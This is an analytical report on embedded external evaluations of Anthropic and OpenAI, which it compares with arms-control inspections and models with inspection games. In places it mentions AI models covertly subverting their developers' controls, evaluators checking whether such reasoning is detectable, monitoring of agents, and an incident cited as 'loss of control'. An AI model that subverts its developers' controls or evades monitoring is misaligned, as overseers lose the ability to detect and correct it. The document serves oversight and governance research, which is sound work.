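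An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. UNSCOM was under similar pressure in June 1995, when Iraq's cooperation on biological weapons depended on a sufficiently positive report. METR and Redwood helped readers by admitting this incentive, but readers still cannot tell how much harsher the report would have been without it.

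Another exercise that summer had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored the agents its staff used. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the devices the researchers used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary had no reliable way to know whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

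### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture remained off limits, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

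These rights belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The report describes the dangers Anthropic sees in its models and how it manages them, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the new review was done. Widening access in stages is a reasonable way to build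 trust, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company in the meantime.

METR itself had been working under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of their text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Such a review can find errors in a declaration's reasoning but is unlikely to find what the declaration omits.

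A company's veto limits what readers can infer even if the company never uses it, because they see only the reviews the company allowed and cannot count any it blocked. Once METR's presence at Anthropic is public and the company has no veto, people will notice if no report appears.

The exclusion of model architecture is harder to assess. An honest company has good reason to keep its designs from competitors, but a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. For example, a developer's design choices partly determine whether a model reasons in readable text, which affects how well anyone can monitor it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic may remove customer data,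 privileged information and architecture from METR's reports. These categories could be both off limits to the researchers and open to redaction.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, objected in Global Security Mag that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell's objection is about p, and the delegated analysis in the Hugging Face investigation supports it. METR would also find it hard to send many more people. Its list of updates reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was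 struggling to hire enough researchers.

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, raises a different concern because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and was to pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agreed that people must be able to trust what evaluators report. Faculty may do careful work, but if Anthropic dislikes the result, Accenture could lose other business as well as its access.

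### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Its post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, said that assessors would receive some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The four agreements differ considerably in how much of this access they give.

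Apollo's arrangement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods and conclusions, including the questions it could not assess. The work will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest, four months after the announcement.

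METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will be able to sample relevant checkpoints, records of what the model did, and OpenAI's monitoring records for that run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment. The second, on which METR and OpenAI had agreed only provisionally, will test OpenAI's monitoring again.

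Transluce, a research lab, will look for omissions and possible improvements in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training. It can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than inspection.

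The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. A dash means that the sources named in this section leave the point open.

| Agreement | Who chooses the checkpoint | Who chooses the scope | Timing | Who controls the published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Probably METR, through its access to internal systems | METR, outside the excluded subjects | – | METR, subject to defined redactions that it may dispute |
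| Anthropic and SecureBio | No checkpoint; SecureBio reviews a written report | One chapter of Anthropic's report | After Anthropic has written the report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI provides a selection | Four agreed claims; OpenAI may withhold information and chooses interviewees | Four months | Apollo, subject to redactions and a restriction on what staff say |
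| OpenAI and METR | METR samples checkpoints from one run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access | – | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI approves the models | OpenAI approves the documents and researchers | – | Transluce, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | Monitoring, debugging and alignment | During training | Goodfire publishes some findings |

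METR's freedom to choose checkpoints within a run is valuable because it stops OpenAI from simply handing over the version that behaved best. But a clean result would mean less if serious misbehaviour could have happened in other runs. As an invented example, suppose METR would have a 90% chance of noticing serious misbehaviour in the run it examines, and an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that any serious misbehaviour during training happened in that run. If there was serious misbehaviour, METR would then have a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) of detecting it. If the outsider initially put the chance of serious misbehaviour at 30%, a clean report would lower that estimate only to about 22%. It would fall to about 4% if METR could examine every run equally well.

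OpenAI did at least define the run by its size. If the evaluator can confirm that no larger run exists, a company that follows such a rule cannot pick the cleanest-looking one. METR used a similar rule in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models at the time, and METR tied the exercise to the companies rather than to a product launch. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

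Apollo's assessment works more like the verification of a declaration. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it had set out four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to defeat its developer's controls:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have never attempted it while in use inside the company.
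- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim concerns everything the models have done inside OpenAI. A single counterexample would disprove it, but to confirm it, someone able to recognise subversion would have to search all the relevant records. If OpenAI selects or withholds some of the records, Apollo may still be able to disprove the claim but will struggle to confirm it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubted that outsiders were ready to verify anything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies do not make the structured, standardised claims that an auditor could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo's four claims partly address the first objection. The second still applies, and would even if evaluators had complete access.

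### Who decides what the public reads

Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control over publication than they announced, and that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's position in some of its talks had changed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer test of its monitoring had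 been an exception.

The agreements announced later are consistent with both the companies' replies and Reuters' account that Anthropic changed its position, so they do not show what the companies had been asking for on 5 October.

The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures address a real risk, but having employees watch evaluators would make it difficult for other employees to speak to them in confidence. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would be awkward for METR, which now has agreements with both companies and too few researchers.

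On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms, announced the next day, match much of the request for openness. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI meets part of that request by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence that supports a finding, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. This limit protects the finding, but readers may still have little except Apollo's word for it. UNSCOM's inspectors had a similar difficulty when they could not reveal what foreign intelligence services had told them. The arrangement will work best if readers already trust Apollo and its findings are unsurprising.

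Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as findings, but it could also keep an employee's accurate warning out of the report. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

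### Access to staff and the three dismissals

Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio. She said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

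OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. But an employee who wanted to report something OpenAI preferred to keep quiet would find it hard to do so unnoticed, so evaluators may miss a lot. Similarly, Iraq kept some of its missile work secret from inspectors until Hussein Kamel fled, because nobody outside the government knew where to look.

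Around the beginning of October, OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees who were among those who knew the evaluators best: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

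OpenAI disputed this. It said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their open letter. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

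Both accounts include contact with outsiders, and they differ mainly on whether the employees revealed anything they should have kept secret. The public cannot settle this without the records. OpenAI did not publish the details and said it generally keeps employment matters private. The former employees know what they told the evaluators, but they also have reputations to defend.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious whichever account is true. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot easily judge what is safe to tell an evaluator. The three warned of this effect in their letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end or reduce its work with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with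 METR in November, but its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomed the November agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them and he thought the company had chosen credible partners. But he argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as part of its obligations under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which looked to Mowshowitz like a retreat. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

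Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied to critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz is right that the terms announced in November give evaluators less access than an ordinary employee, who can read internal messages and approach colleagues without asking the company first. METR proposed in October that, ideally, evaluators would be able to use the training code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same question would, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had agreed to less. "Employee-like" is a loose standard, though. METR's access at Anthropic also falls short of a typical researcher's if it excludes the architecture of the models. OpenAI described its agreements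 as a first phase, so it could still provide the employee-like access it promised.

OpenAI's limits could also have ordinary causes. The company had recently suffered serious security failures, four organisations were arriving, and each extra account or laptop is another way for information to leak. This risk explains the restrictions on source code or unreleased models better than it explains the rule that evaluators need permission to talk to staff who approach them. Fear of leaks may partly explain that rule too, given what OpenAI alleged about the three employees it dismissed.

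### What the law compels

Anthropic and OpenAI could negotiate most of these terms because few laws gave outsiders a right to choose what they examined. The main exception is the EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and may ask for source code. The Commission decides what to request and can fine a developer that refuses.

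Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so no auditor could use its law to demand a checkpoint or an interview in 2026. A lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over some records sooner. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, including ones the other would not have chosen to show an evaluator.

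## Which features of an inspection regime make it costly to pose as honest

We can judge each term of an inspection agreement by how much it raises the chance of catching an actor with a hidden aim and how much it burdens an honest one.

In the signalling model, with B = 10, R = 20, c = 5 and L = 100, an actor with a hidden aim accepts inspection if it thinks the detection probability p is below p* = 0.25. An inspection term is useful if it raises the actor's estimate of p above 0.25 and honest actors are still willing to accept inspection. The numbers in the examples are invented, and the several examples that involve AI companies do not imply that any real company has a hidden aim.

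### Who chooses what to examine

Suppose a company has ten checkpoints of a model and wants to hide how one of them behaves. If the company picks three checkpoints for the testers, it leaves that one out, and p is zero however good the tests are. The same is true of ten buildings at a weapons plant.

If the testers draw three checkpoints at random, they have a 30% chance of including the bad one. Suppose their tests have a sensitivity of 80%, the share of cases in which they reveal the problem when the testers have the bad checkpoint. The chance of detection is then p = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The random draw adds very little burden for an honest company, which has to supply three checkpoints either way. But 0.24 is still just below p*, so a company with something to hide would accept the inspection and hope that the draw misses the bad checkpoint.

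Repeating the inspection raises p, the chance of detection, well above the threshold. If each of four independent rounds has a 0.76 chance of missing, the chance that all four miss is 0.76⁴, or about 0.33, so p is about 0.67.

Inspection rounds may not be fully independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests can never detect a particular problem, and that otherwise each round has a 30% chance of detecting it. One round then has a 0.24 chance of detecting the problem. Four rounds have a chance of about 0.61, compared with 0.67 if the rounds were independent, because repeating a test that cannot detect the problem does not help.

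The testers should also draw from all ten checkpoints each time. If they saved effort by skipping the ones they had already tested, the company would know which ones were exempt from further testing and could put the hidden version in place of one of them. Iraq did something similar when it moved containers of equipment between sites around Baghdad.

A random draw only works if the list is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Developers also have research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If there is a 50% chance the company left the bad checkpoint off the list, p over four rounds falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and extra rounds cannot raise it above 0.5.

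Companies can also influence the result by choosing the inspector. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It also recommends disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

### When to examine it

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies how to spread a few inspections over a fixed period. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

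The simplest interesting case has two nights, and the inspector can patrol on only one. The smuggler may make one trip, and finds out whether the inspector patrolled on the first night. The inspector scores +1 for catching the smuggler, −1 for missing a trip and 0 if there is no trip. If the inspector announces the date, the smuggler goes on the other night and the inspector scores −1.

If the inspector keeps the date secret, the scores are as follows.

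| | Smuggler goes on night 1 | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector patrols on night 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the patrol | −1 | 0 |

If the smuggler waits on night 1 and sees the inspector patrol, the smuggler can travel safely on night 2, and the score is −1. If both wait, the inspector is certain to patrol on night 2, so the smuggler stays home and the score is 0.

Let x be the chance that the inspector patrols on night 1. If the smuggler makes a trip that night, the inspector's average score is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. If the smuggler waits, it is −x. The smuggler will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by setting x = 1/3, which makes both scores −1/3. If the inspector tossed a coin instead, the smuggler would wait and the inspector would average −1/2. Patrolling on night 1 leaves night 2 unguarded, so the inspector should usually wait.

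Secrecy about the date thus cuts the expected loss by two-thirds without a single extra inspection. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. With these scores, n periods and m inspections, the inspector's average is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Over twelve months, the expected loss is about 0.85 with one inspection, 0.42 with four and 0.18 with six. The best plan does not depend on how many violations the other side intends, so inspectors can follow it without knowing whether they have already missed one.

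The inspector can also publish the probability of an inspection. Even catching a violation is bad news for an inspector, because it means the agreement has failed. Suppose a catch scores −0.5 for the inspector instead of +1, while the smuggler's gains and losses stay the same. Without a public commitment, the inspector averages about −0.67. Von Stengel shows that the inspector does better by committing to a lottery that the other side can verify. If the probability of a patrol on night 1 is just above one in three, the smuggler's best choice is to obey the law while an inspection remains, which raises the inspector's average to about −0.33. A contract could therefore state how likely a visit is in any month without giving the date.

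These results assume that the other side can see when an inspection has happened. If the smuggler could not tell whether the inspector had patrolled on night 1, the inspector could toss a coin to decide when to patrol and would catch any trip half the time. Under the original scores, this would reduce the expected loss to zero.

An AI developer normally knows when testers arrive and leave, and may change a model's filters or software tools afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. It also recommends automatic monitoring between full audits and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

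Surprise visits disrupt an honest company's work. An embedded evaluator can make unannounced checks with much less disruption.

### Why false alarms matter

Real inspections sometimes accuse honest actors, a possibility this section has so far ignored. The measurements in a material balance always contain some error, and *Inspection games in arms control* describes how reliance on material balances brought statistical decision theory into the models. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which making a test more sensitive often produces more false alarms. An AI evaluator might mistake a software fault for deception, or a failed experiment for a concealed training run.

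If each round has a 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest actor has about an 8% chance of at least one over four rounds. If outsiders believe the accusation and impose the full loss L, the honest actor faces the same calculation as a dishonest one, and accepts inspection because 8% is below the 25% threshold. At 10% a round, the risk over four rounds is about 34%, so the honest actor refuses too, and outsiders can't use refusal to tell who has a hidden aim.

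False alarms also limit how often inspectors can usefully return. If each round adds 5 to the direct cost, four rounds cost 20 and the threshold falls to 10%. An honest actor still accepts, because the risk of a false alarm over four rounds is 8%. A fifth round would raise that risk to nearly 10% and lower the threshold to 5%, so the honest actor would refuse.

A second check before anyone makes an accusation can greatly reduce the risk to honest actors. Suppose each round of inspection has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm, and an independent check clears nine out of ten false alarms and confirms nine out of ten genuine findings. Over four rounds, an honest actor's risk of being falsely accused falls from 34% to about 4%, while p, the chance of catching a dishonest actor, falls only from 0.67 to 0.62. The inspected party should also have a chance to correct factual errors, but the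 agreement needs a deadline so that the party cannot use the time to remove evidence.

### Evidence that the inspected party does not control

Outside evidence is the main remedy for an incomplete list. Companies that rent out computing power already keep billing records showing which chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates these records as usable now. A developer that rents its chips cannot alter the provider's records, just as Iraq could not alter the records of the firms that had sold it growth media.

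Suppose a developer's declared projects account for 80% of the computing time on its bills. The other 20% might be failed experiments, routine customer use or an undeclared training run. Auditors can ask the developer to explain the gap, though the gap alone does not prove concealment. Comparing declarations with bills works less well for developers that own their data centres, because they keep the records themselves. Also, one provider's records do not show what a customer rented elsewhere.

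Employees may know what the missing computing time was for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways of checking compliance with rules on AI. Neither needs new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

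Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of telling an inspector. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. If legal protection and a private channel raise each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance rises to about 64%. If only five people know, it is about 10%, even at the 2% rate. These figures assume that employees decide separately, but one well-publicised dismissal could frighten all of them at once.

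Interviews need to be private for the same reason. The risks to an honest company are that employees may reveal trade secrets or make accusations that turn out to be false. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reporting channels, which would reduce the first risk. Inspectors can reduce the second by treating a report as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

### Publication, disclosed limits and refusal

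Discovery deters an actor only if it has consequences. If a company can block publication, its risk of public exposure is the chance that inspectors find the problem multiplied by the chance that their finding is published. Suppose the four-round inspection has a 67% chance of finding the problem, but the company would veto nine out of ten damaging reports. The veto then cuts the risk of public exposure to about 7%, well below p*.

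Narrow redactions can protect an honest company's secrets without giving it a veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. If a regulator sees the full version, the company has less to gain from redacting evidence of wrongdoing.

Disclosing the limits on inspectors' access lets a company that allowed a thorough search get more credit for a clean report than one that allowed a brief tour, though it does not raise p. An honest company loses almost nothing by disclosing the limits, unless describing them would reveal a secret.

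*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four standard levels of assurance. Level 1 covers a particular AI system, usually over a few weeks, and level 2 adds internal documents, computing records and interviews over several months. Audits at these levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Level 3 involves years of oversight, full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern. Level 4 would add continuous checks designed to detect active deception. In January 2026 the paper judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, so a clean report at the time could not have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive.

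An agreement should also specify in advance what follows a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could presume that a state refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make refusal itself a violation. This raises R, but even when R is 60, the threshold is 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 of the four-round inspection. A higher R also keeps honest actors in a regime with many false alarms, because even a 34% risk of a false alarm is now below the threshold.

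The regime also needs a response to partial refusals. If a company can withdraw a checkpoint without penalty after it is drawn for testing, it can withdraw the bad one whenever the testers draw it, and p returns to zero. An honest company might also withdraw a checkpoint for security reasons, so the rules could first require the company to offer another way to answer the testers' question. If it offers nothing, the public report should record this and the agreed penalty should apply.

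A penalty deters a company only if the company expects someone to impose it. Syria ignored the OPCW's 90-day deadline in 2020 and lost little more than voting rights.

### Checking AI training through computer chips

Some researchers hope to get better evidence from the chips that train AI models. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of specialised chips for several months. Few companies can make such chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. This makes new chips relatively easy to count. A register of chips might therefore do for AI some of what a material balance does for uranium.

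Inspectors would have to check that a declaration was correct, meaning that known chips did what their owner declared, and complete, meaning that the owner had no other chips.

A method called proof-of-learning tests correctness. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks stretches at random, repeats the calculations and checks that they lead from one snapshot to the next. If a training run has 100,000 steps and the developer falsified 1% of them, a verifier who repeats 300 random steps has about a 95% chance of checking at least one false step. If the developer falsified only 0.1%, the chance drops to about 26%.

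*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies random checking to training on older chips. A secure processor recalculates a small random selection of steps and stops the training if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. The paper aims to certify a privacy guarantee, but the same kind of sampling could support an inspection. A successful check shows that the declared process produced the declared model, but not that the training data were harmless or that the developer had no other models. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

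*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a tap on every data cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all the data that passed, which are short codes that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. When data passed through a cable, the data centre's operator could not tell whether the auditor would check it, which in Dresher's game corresponds to not knowing which nights the inspector is patrolling. The system is still a design, and the paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

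Many of the other tools also need development. Ansari assessed 20 of them and found that those most needed for verifying a treaty were the least mature. Physical inspections, billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are available now. Proof-of-learning and tamper-resistant meters built into chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *OVIG* (2026) adds that cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation for routine use on large models, and that secure chips have weaknesses too.

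Even tools that work now can produce many false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs of either kind. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so most flags would be wrong.

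Completeness is harder still. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Satellite pictures can help find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed every smaller one. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

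The estimate of 10 megawatts comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. A company would probably also find it harder than a state to hide so many chips, because its suppliers, builders and electricity company would know about them. But as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips, smaller facilities will matter more. Hardware checks that cannot find hidden facilities have the same weakness as the safeguards in Iraq before 1991, which covered only what Iraq had declared.

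### When inspection exposes too much

Making inspections more thorough can make them unacceptable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it gives the other side a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If no inspection can meet both conditions, no agreement is possible, even between states that would both prefer to stop arming.

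Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it saw no other way to be sure of Germany. States had more success limiting large warships, which they could count by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the exposure would be mild.

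Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. They argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This explanation fits the confrontations at the palaces, but not Iraq's concealment before 1995.

In the signalling model, this trade-off makes c rise with p. Suppose c starts at 5, and each extra 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth another 15. An honest state accepts only while c is below 30, so it refuses any inspection with p above about 0.17, including even the single random draw, at 0.24. If inspectors could reduce the extra exposure per 10 points from 15 to 2, c would be about 18 for the four-round inspection, and the honest state would accept it. It would still be better off accepting with a 2% false-alarm rate.

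Managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, is meant to achieve this. An AI company can also use tiers of secrecy. It might show its most sensitive code to only two members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and give the others less sensitive material. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such arrangements and notes that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. But the audit then depends on those two people having the skill to recognise a problem and enough freedom to report it.

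Software may ease the trade-off further, which could make it milder for AI than for the military. A computer could test a model and report only whether it passed, so that no outsider saw the weights, whereas someone has to enter a laboratory to swab a bench. Baker and Ansari both discuss running checks on small computing clusters that the two sides trust and guard together. However, both sides would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the computer, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to do.

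Inspected parties can also use these protections to hide things. A company could label an embarrassing record a trade secret, or a state could move a banned project to a protected building. They gain less from doing so if a human expert or a trusted computer still examines every protected item in some form. Baker and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that inspection without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs the system.

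In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that had expected the other side to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Ranking the features

We can rank the features by removing them one at a time from a strong regime. Suppose testers have a complete list of ten checkpoints and draw three at random in each of four surprise rounds. Their tests are 80% sensitive, and nobody can block their report. The chance of detection and exposure is then 0.67.

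| Feature removed | Chance of detection and exposure | What the feature costs an honest company |
|---|---|---|
| Testers choose the checkpoints | 0 | Very little |
| Penalty for withdrawing a drawn checkpoint | 0 | Little, if it can offer another way to check |
| Publication without a veto | 0.07, if the company blocks nine out of ten damaging reports | Some embarrassment; redactions protect secrets |
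| Surprise | As low as 0, if the company has time to remove the bad checkpoint | Some disruption |
| Outside evidence that the list is complete | 0.33, if there is a 50% chance that the bad checkpoint is missing from it | Possibly high, because records and interviews can expose secrets |
| Repeated rounds | 0.24 | More staff time and more false alarms |
| Disclosed limits on access | 0.67 | Almost nothing |

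The testers' right to choose items ranks first because it burdens an honest company so little and because p is zero without it. A penalty for withdrawing items ranks second, since a company that can withdraw them freely can override the testers' choice. Publication that the company cannot veto and surprise inspections follow. Each of these four features stops the company from removing either the evidence or the finding.

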